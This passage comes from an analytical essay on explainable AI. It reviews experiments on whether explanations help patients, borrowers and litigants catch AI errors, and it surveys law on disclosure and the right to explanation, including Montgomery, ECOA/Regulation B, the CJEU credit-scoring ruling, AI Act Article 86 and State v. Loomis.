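This resembles the finding on loans, where about half of American consumers wanted to know what to do differently next time. A counterfactual is useful to someone who can act on it, but it describes what would change the program's output, not necessarily what would change the real outcome. A change that lowers a patient's score may not lower her actual risk, and a doctor is more likely than she is to notice the difference.

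Someone who prefers counterfactuals may accept as much opacity as someone who prefers mechanisms. A hospital could settle that disagreement by giving doctors and patients different explanations of the same prediction, without changing the AI system. Different explanations would not settle the disagreement if patients refused a black box that doctors wanted to use. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment with a dermatology tool that also included both laypeople and primary care physicians, but the experiment examined how explanations affect people, not how much opacity they would accept.

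### What doctors think patients want

The physicians in Diprose's survey described their own preference, not what they thought patients want. Comparing their answers with the British jurors' votes for the black box in health care therefore doesn't show that professionals overestimate how much laypeople want explanations.

A fair test would compare laypeople's answers with professionals' predictions of those answers. The polling company Gallup made such a comparison for comfort with AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* that more than half of American adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment if a clinician could review and override them. Yesil (2026) reports in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* that only 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with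 AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the share who were.

These clinicians overestimated their patients' reluctance, though some may have imagined AI decisions that they had no right to override. But patients who are comfortable with AI may still want an explanation. In the international hospital survey by Busch and colleagues, patients' general attitudes to AI varied widely with their health, while their preference for a comprehensible diagnosis hardly did. A doctor who misjudges how comfortable patients are with AI could therefore still be right about how much they want to know.

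When asked directly, the clinicians in the ECG interviews were unsure whether patients would prefer explainable AI. Most pointed out that patients generally don't see their ECGs or help interpret them. One doctor said that "nine times out of ten" explaining things to patients just makes them more anxious. Others felt a duty to tell patients that an algorithm had contributed to a decision. Overall, the clinicians agreed that patients want accurate systems that doctors trust, and want a doctor to be responsible for what happens.

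This is close to how the British jurors reasoned about strokes. It fits less well with Busch's patients, most of whom preferred a comprehensible diagnosis to a more accurate one, or with the 72% of Americans in Pew's June survey who said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about its use of AI. If the ECG clinicians were wrong about their patients, they probably underestimated how much information those patients wanted.

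In the skin cancer survey, dermatologists also gave explainability less weight than patients did, so a dermatologist who assumed that patients share her priorities would underestimate how much it matters to them. People made a similar mistake in the British experiment on welfare benefits, where those who didn't claim benefits overestimated how willing claimants were to let an AI decide.

This evidence doesn't support the claim that doctors overestimate the demand for explanations, though it doesn't prove that they underestimate it either. A follow-up to the skin cancer survey could test both possibilities by giving dermatologists the same choices again and asking them to answer as they think a patient would.

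## Whether explanations help the people who ask for them

People often ask for an explanation so that they can judge whether a decision about them is right. To test whether explanations help with this, researchers randomly assign people to see different explanations of an AI system's output and measure how well they spot its mistakes. In experiments on skin cancer and credit, laypeople who were told more about an AI's reasons followed it more readily or felt more confident, but were often worse at noticing its mistakes. Doctors seem harder to mislead, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

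### Laypeople judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both groups. They showed 12 photographs to each of 623 people without medical training and asked whether each photograph showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Participants answered once with advice from an AI and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI classified ten correctly and two incorrectly, which is close to its normal accuracy.

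Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had contributed most to the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The written explanations were post hoc, because GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote them for predictions that a different model had made.

The table shows how many percentage points participants' accuracy changed with the AI's advice.

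| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of photographs in each (ten and two). For the written explanation, that is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7.

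The written explanation mainly made people more likely to follow the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, it increased the benefit of right advice by 56% and the damage from wrong advice by 45%. If it had helped people tell good advice from bad, the damage would have shrunk.

Despite this automation bias, relying on the AI was a good strategy overall, because the AI was right 83% of the time and participants working alone were right only 70% of the time. With its help they reached 76%, so they would have done better by copying every answer. The written explanation raised accuracy by making people rely on the AI more, not by making them better at judging moles.

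That works only while the AI is accurate. If the effects in the table held at other levels of accuracy, the written explanation would do more harm than a bare prediction once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. A patient would need to know how accurate the AI is for people like her to decide whether to let the explanation persuade her, and the explanation doesn't include that information.

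Xu and colleagues describe a harmless but unusual mole that the AI classified as melanoma. The written explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. This is a real warning sign, but a layperson had no way of knowing that it isn't enough to diagnose melanoma. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, participants trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar photographs, especially when the dermatologists had rated the explanations poorly.

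The four versions did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but wrong advice did more damage when it came with a written explanation, and that effect was statistically significant (p = 0.035). Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. A more cautious explanation might mislead fewer people, but it might also persuade fewer to follow good advice.

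If Clairity added a written explanation to its scores, the woman with the mammogram would face the same difficulty. The explanation would probably make her more willing to have the extra scan, whether or not her score was right.

### How well doctors resist bad advice

The 153 primary care physicians in the study had the harder task of entering their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with hundreds of skin diseases to choose from. Their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points when they used it.

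Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about two points, whichever explanation came with it. Since the AI was right in roughly four cases out of five, the gain from correct advice must have averaged about 27 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors by relying on their own expertise. In Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

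However, the physicians started with few correct answers. Someone who would have misdiagnosed a rash anyway can follow the AI to a different wrong diagnosis without becoming less accurate. The laypeople started with 70% correct, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much more.

To make a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They classified people as deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right, and found more such people among the students. But people who lack knowledge can fit this definition without deferring to the AI. A physician with an 11.5% chance of a correct diagnosis on each case would misdiagnose all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong about 74% of the time, even if she ignored the AI. Weaker students would do so even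 more often.

The study also doesn't show that doctors are better off without explanations. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 points with the written explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The written explanation also raised the correlation between the doctors' confidence and their accuracy from 0.08, when they worked without AI, to 0.49. This is useful because a doctor who can tell when she may be wrong can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist.

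Whether the AI's advice came first affected doctors too. When they saw it, along with a written explanation, before forming their own opinion, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they answered first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

Explanations looked more helpful in an experiment with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from scans and short case descriptions. Some worked alone, and the rest got advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2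 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. Part of the benefit may have come from slightly better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. The list of five diagnoses, which also came with reasons, hardly helped.

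Persuasive explanations can mislead even experts. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that AI advice with explanations can lead to worse decisions than advice alone.

### Borrowers challenging a refusal

Unlike a doctor, a borrower already has the decision and must choose whether to contest it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested 8,860 British adults on this task. Participants imagined applying for credit and saw the details of five applicants, each with a decision and an explanation. They had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

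The researchers built a simple credit algorithm from real credit records. It was a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about matters such as income and past debts, which predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next year. Two of its five decisions were correct, an approval and a refusal. The other three were wrong refusals:

- In one, the algorithm had used wrong data. It recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
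- In another, it had considered only debt collection accounts and ignored everything in the applicant's favour, including an income of £180,000.
- In the last, it had failed to consider important information such as the applicant's income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where the data came from and the average for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm had used it. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had considered, how important each one was, and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third added the source and average for each factor, and the fourth also gave the exact rule behind the decision.

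| | List of data | Factors | Factors with sources and averages | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
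| All five judged correctly, on average | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |

Some of these figures come from adding rounded differences to the result for the list of data, so they may be a point out.

People who saw the list of data made the best judgments overall, but were the least confident and the least satisfied with the information. Those who saw the exact rule were the most likely to consider the information sufficient and made the worst judgments. People who saw the list were worse at spotting wrong data, but only by two or three points.

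The factor explanations for the last applicant left out income. The applicant's profile showed an income of £280,000 a year, so an attentive reader could have noticed that the algorithm hadn't used it. Yet people who saw these explanations challenged the refusal less often than people who couldn't tell which data the algorithm had used.

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that an error stands out more when there is less to read. The factor explanations listed fewer data points, which could explain why people found the wrong entry slightly more often. The other is that seeing an algorithm's logic encourages people to check whether it followed that logic instead of asking whether the logic makes sense. A borrower who reads that the algorithm refuses anyone with a recent debt collection account may confirm that she had one without questioning the rule.

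Adding the rule was the only difference between the last two explanations, and it reduced challenges to the reliance on one factor from 71% to 59%, which supports the second hypothesis. But the researchers did not design the experiment to find out why people made these choices, and they present both hypotheses as speculation.

People who saw the list of data accepted the correct refusal about as often as everyone else. At least for that applicant, they distinguished between good and bad decisions rather than becoming more suspicious of every refusal. A more serious problem is that participants could verify an error only when the data were wrong. The other two refusals counted as wrong because they differed from the researchers' own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. Someone could reasonably have thought that a person with a debt collection account was a bad risk despite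 a high income.

Which explanation works better overall also depends on how common each type of error is. The factor explanation scored about two points higher than the list of data when the data were wrong, but an average of 8.5 points lower on the other two errors. It would therefore catch more wrong refusals if mistakes in the data were more than about four times as common as mistakes in the algorithm's logic. The experiment doesn't show how common either is among real lenders.

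Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment on loan decisions in which some people saw no explanation. Its 121 participants were split into three groups of about 40. Those who saw no explanation followed 62.0% of the AI's wrong recommendations, those who saw the factors behind the recommendations followed 62.5%, and those who saw a predicted outcome followed 70.9%. With groups this small, the higher rate for predicted outcomes could be due to chance. There was no sign that listing the factors helped people notice bad advice.

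### Litigants deciding whether to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin examined how explanations affect people's willingness to contest a court decision. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, they asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants got an explanation of how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

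Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation.

An explanation that persuades a litigant not to appeal may save her the cost and strain of losing if the ruling was right, but it may stop her from getting the ruling corrected if it was wrong. Participants considered an imagined ruling with no right or wrong answer, so the reported results can't separate these two effects.

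Suppose that 100 people lose their cases, ten of them wrongly, and that appeals succeed only against wrong rulings. Without explanations, half of each group appeals, which makes 45 hopeless appeals and five justified ones. If explanations discourage everyone equally and only 40% appeal, those numbers fall to 36 and four. Nine people avoid a pointless appeal, but one more wrong ruling stands. That could be worthwhile in disputes over small debts but terrible in criminal cases. An explanation that exposed errors would instead discourage people with correct rulings from appealing and encourage those with wrong ones.

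Explaining how the AI had reached its recommendation lowered people's intention to appeal by 0.93 points. Explaining how the AI works lowered it by 0.80 points, about 86% as much. This second explanation can be the same for every litigant, and if so, it can't reveal a mistake in a particular case. The small difference between the two effects therefore suggests that the first explanation mostly reassured people.

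The researchers found that explanations increased people's trust in the process mainly by making them feel respected. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations show that a court respects people's need to understand a decision affecting them.

Feeling respected has value even when it doesn't change the outcome. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting litigants contest decisions, correcting errors and respecting their dignity. An explanation that makes people feel respected but less inclined to appeal may serve their dignity but leave more errors uncorrected. A court could reduce this risk by also explaining how to appeal, but the Dublin results don't show whether that would restore people's willingness to appeal.

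Evidence from real cases is missing. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how organisations evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK had affected the people whose cases went through them.

### Lenders who choose not to look

Explanations can also protect affected people indirectly, if the professional making the decision reads them and notices a problem. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people would do so when they could choose. The 2,512 online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and made decisions about real $10,000 loans (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*).

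Participants considered pairs of unemployed borrowers. An AI gave one borrower in each pair less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans. Many could also choose whether to see the AI's risk scores and an explanation of them.

In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, even though looking was free. These choices suggest much less interest in explanations than doctors and bank employees express in surveys. But a loan officer has less reason to look at an explanation than the applicant he refuses, so the 45% figure is weak evidence of how many applicants would read one.

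Chan also varied how participants earned their bonus. Some got a fixed $0.50, and others got $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in the risk scores but 8.8 points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*. They were especially likely to avoid it when they knew it might reveal that the AI had used race and gender.

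*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan's (2025) registered plan, included a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. Without the demographic information, the difference between the two bonus schemes almost disappeared. Participants with money at stake apparently avoided learning that a profitable decision might be discriminatory, but had no objection to explanations in general.

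Their reluctance mattered because the information could change decisions. When an explanation showed that race and gender had contributed to a high risk score, participants were 7.4 points more likely to treat both borrowers equally. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, also found that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. Participants in Chan's study disapproved of wilful ignorance in others. When they could reduce the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation, their penalties were 51% higher if that person had chosen not to find out about the bias.

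An explanation that a loan officer can skip is therefore weak protection for the applicant, particularly if the lender pays its staff based on repayments. The participants were not professional loan officers, who may have habits or legal training that make them look at explanations more often. But professionals stand to gain more than an extra 50 cents from a profitable decision.

People may also skip useful explanations for a more innocent reason. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants to judge a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. The borrower had been out of work for two years, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the time studying for a professional certificate.

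This lowered the amount participants would pay for the explanation by 25.6%, although it should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the high score, participants would now know that the AI had probably misjudged the borrower. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through how the two pieces of information fitted together.

Affected people often have this kind of private information. A borrower knows why she stopped working, and a defendant knows whether an arrest on his record belongs to someone else. If they also fail to see how they could combine an explanation with what they know, experiments in which people trade accuracy for explanation may underestimate how much an explanation could help them.

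### Satisfying people and catching errors

A lender choosing among the four credit explanations would pick the exact rule if it asked customers which one gave them enough information, the list of factors if it asked how confident they felt, and the list of data if it measured how often they judged decisions correctly. The first two measures cost less and produce more flattering results, and a lender may even prefer an explanation that discourages complaints.

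The lender would also go wrong by giving customers the explanation they ask for. Consumer Reports respondents most often requested all the factors and how much each one mattered. That closely resembles the factor explanation, which made British participants less likely to challenge two of the three wrong refusals.

People can still have good reasons to want an explanation. Someone who wants to improve her chances next time needs to know which factors counted, and people who saw the factor explanation were 18 points better at identifying the most important one. She may also want an explanation because she wants to be treated with respect. The experiments show only that people who want an explanation aren't necessarily good at predicting which kind will help them find a mistake.

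Lay people's demand for explanations is therefore better evidence about whether they should get one, and what they want it for, than about what it should contain. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argues that developers should design and evaluate explanations for a specific purpose. To find out whether explanations help borrowers contest decisions, a lender could plant known errors in test cases and count how many borrowers find them, as Belton and colleagues did. To find out whether explanations help borrowers qualify next time, the lender would have to check whether those who follow the advice get a loan, which none of these experiments measured.

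The skin cancer results also suggest that the person who wants an explanation isn't always the best person to check it. A debt adviser or defence lawyer who knows the field might use a detailed explanation of an algorithm's logic to find a flaw that the client would miss. But that knowledge helps only if the adviser has a reason to look for flaws, and the loan officers in Chan's experiment often had a reason to avoid doing so.

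A lender can show an applicant a list of the data it holds about her, and where the data came from, even if its algorithm is a complete black box. Of the participants who saw such a list, 92% caught the wrong entry. A defendant with a COMPAS score could check his arrests and age in the same way without anyone revealing the formula, but he wouldn't know how much a mistake had affected his score.

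## How law has already chosen whose standard counts

Judges and legislators have been deciding for decades how much doctors, lenders and courts must explain. Doctors used to have to tell patients what doctors usually disclose, but in some places they must now disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Credit law gives refused applicants a right to reasons, whether or not lenders agree with it. Defendants facing a risk score have had much weaker rights to an explanation, at least in Wisconsin's leading case.

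### From the doctors' standard to the patient's

The older medical rule comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 English case. John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors neither gave him a muscle relaxant nor warned him of the risk. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. When later courts applied this test to warnings, a patient's right to be told something depended largely on whether doctors customarily disclosed it.

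In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the US federal appeals court in Washington rejected professional custom as the measure of what doctors must tell patients. A surgeon had operated on 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury's back without mentioning a roughly 1% risk of paralysis, and Canterbury ended up partly paralysed. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding on treatment. Roughly half of US states use a patient-based standard like this, while most of the others still rely on professional custom.

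The UK Supreme Court followed in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and small, which meant a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk, partly because she believed women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

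### What a doctor would have to tell a patient about a black box

AI already helps British doctors read prostate scans and assess strokes, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026). Under *Bolam*, a doctor using such a system could lawfully say nothing about it if a responsible body of colleagues also said nothing. The habits of the ECG clinicians who thought that explanations mostly make patients anxious would then help set the legal standard.

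*Montgomery* would probably require the doctor to tell the woman with the mammogram more. A reasonable patient deciding on an extra scan would want to know that the score is only a probability, that such models often rank women wrongly, and that accuracy may vary between groups. She might also want to know that her doctor can't check the score. Once she asks what put her over the threshold, he knows the answer matters to her, and he should at least admit that he doesn't have one.

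But *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* require doctors to disclose risks and alternatives, not to explain how a test works. A doctor can therefore comply by telling the patient that the system is opaque, without making it less opaque. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court also warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical information, so a long printout of SHAP values would be a poor way to comply.

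In *McCulloch v. Forth Valley* (2023), the UK Supreme Court limited what the patient's standard covers. It held that professional opinion determines which alternative treatments are reasonable, and the doctor must then tell the patient about those. If the same reasoning applies to tests, doctors would decide whether a readable but less accurate risk model is a reasonable alternative to a black-box one. The patient could choose between the two only if her doctor considered both reasonable.

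Polls are some evidence of what a reasonable patient wants to know, and Pew's results suggest that most patients would want to be told about the use of AI. But a patient who wants to know might still make the same decision once told. Under *Canterbury*, an injured patient who sues must also show that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment if the doctor had disclosed the risk. A patient who learned that AI had recommended a scan, but whom the scan hadn't harmed, would have no injury to sue over.

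Some legislatures have added specific duties to tell patients about AI. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients, and a second law extended this duty in January 2026 to AI used in health care services and treatment generally. Since January 2025, California has required AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. These laws give patients the notice that most of them want, but they don't require anyone to explain a particular result.

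Quebec goes further. *The Right to Explanation in AI* describes a health-care law there that entitles patients, on request, to the reasons for an automated decision and the main factors and parameters behind it. Patients can also have the information corrected and put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision. These rights apply only to decisions based exclusively on automated processing, which the article calls a loophole of sorts. If a doctor looks at the score before ordering the scan, the patient would probably lose the right to the reasons.

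### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones, so they may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. They can send the reasons immediately or tell the applicant that she has a right to request them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or an algorithm made the decision, which fits the Consumer Reports finding that people want much the same explanation from both.

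The regulation's official commentary describes how a lender that uses a points system can choose which reasons to report. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose she gets 20 points for existing debt and 40 for payment history, while applicants who barely passed averaged 30 and 52. Her shortfalls are 10 and 12, so payment history comes first. The lender may instead use the average of all applicants. If those averages were 35 and 50, her shortfalls would be 15 and 10, and debt would come first.

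Both answers would be lawful. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so if there are a dozen factors, the choice of comparison group could determine which ones she is told about. Lenders with black-box models commonly do something similar, using SHAP or a related method to compare the applicant with a reference group and then translating the factors that hurt her most into short phrases.

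Even a compliant letter will omit much of what people told Consumer Reports they want. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, how much it mattered, or what she could do differently.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed in a circular that the duty applies in full to lenders using complex algorithms. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the circular applied even to models so opaque that the lender can't accurately identify its own reasons. The CFPB added in a footnote that lenders must be able to validate post hoc explanations, which may be impossible for some models. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders may not choose reasons from the regulation's sample checklist if none of them accurately describes why they refused credit.

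The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing them did not change either one. In its library entry on CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, refers readers to its own note on the "continued vitality" of 67 withdrawn documents. A lender must still give specific reasons, although it now has less official guidance on how accurate a post hoc explanation has to be.

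### The Austrian phone contract

Europe's leading case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. According to the judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the remaining information.

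An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed CK more information. The company supplied nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again. The new court's expert concluded that she needed at least the data used about her, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule during the surrounding year, so that she could check the information.

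On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a person whose credit is assessed automatically a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own.

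The expert had asked what someone would need to verify the score, while the court asked what CK would need to understand and challenge it. The court didn't rule out disclosing more. *Explaining Explainability*, a white paper on credit scoring (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), says the right to an explanation could in principle extend even to the numbers a model has learned, if they help the person contest the result. A separate part of the same GDPR article entitles CK to see her personal data and check it for errors.

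The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Such information is often useful advice, but the expert's examples of the data involved were date of birth, address and sex. Learning that she would have passed if she were older or lived elsewhere would do little to help CK qualify next time, though it might give her grounds for a discrimination claim.

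A lender must explain its model's decisions even when the model is complex, so a lender that can't describe the principles its model applies seems to have no lawful way of letting the model decide alone. The court required an account of the principles "actually applied", but did not consider whether an approximation such as SHAP qualifies.

A company also cannot withhold an explanation simply by invoking trade secrecy. If it believes an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with EU law.

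The ruling also weakened the old objection that the GDPR contains a right to explanation only in a non-binding recital, a view recorded in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments about medical AI. The court found the right in a binding article and used the recital to interpret that article.

These rights apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a bank can't always avoid them by having an employee sign off on a score. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also gives borrowers the right to human intervention, to a clear explanation of the credit assessment,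 including its logic and risks, and to ask for a review of the decision.

### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human makes the final decision.

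Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, therefore concludes that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR explanation does. Article 86 also covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used for jobs, essential services, law enforcement and the courts.

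Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A week before that date, amendments took effect that postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, so the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, did not change.

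The right may have little effect before December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Another clause exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers a scoring system that a company introduces today. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. A person refused a job this month could cite Article 86, but the employer would have a strong argument that it doesn't yet apply.

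Most patients can't rely on Article 86 of the AI Act to demand an explanation of an AI recommendation. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) presents the Act as a legal basis for such demands, but Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. AI-enabled medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, as a note from the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, so the article doesn't cover the typical program that reads scans. It does cover emergency triage systems, which Annex III lists.

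The GDPR offers patients little more, since a clinician usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may take away their right to an explanation. She cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms, regardless of their experience. A patient could argue that a doctor who draws strongly on a score is like the lender in *SCHUFA*, but a doctor who examined her and considered other evidence could reasonably answer that the cases differ. If her argument fails, she depends on national law, which still governs most patients' rights in the EU, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*.

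### A secret score in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Supreme Court faced a similar conflict over a secret score in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

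Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. The court disagreed because he could see the score and check the answers behind it, which came from public records and his own interview, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But checking the answers didn't let him find faults in how COMPAS weighed them.

The court allowed COMPAS with conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must include warnings that the vendor keeps the weights secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether they rate minority defendants too high. They must also say that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers designed it for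 the corrections department, not for sentencing.

These warnings are addressed to the judge, on the assumption that a professional can allow for opacity. But a judge who reads that a score may be biased still doesn't know whether to adjust it, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

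In CK, as in the Wisconsin case, a company used trade secrecy to protect a score that had counted against someone. The European court ruled that a judge or regulator must see the protected information before deciding how much of it the person could have, whereas the Wisconsin court approved the use of COMPAS without seeing how it worked.

Other authorities have been stricter. In *State v. Walls* (2017), which involved a different tool, a Kansas appeals court held that a judge had violated a man's right to due process by refusing to let him see his full risk assessment. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection. It also lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores, and the companies that build the tools can't use trade secrecy to prevent it. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada found that the prison service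 had broken the law by using risk tools without checking that they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. That ruling protects prisoners by requiring evidence of accuracy, even if no one explains their individual scores.

### Who may give up an explanation

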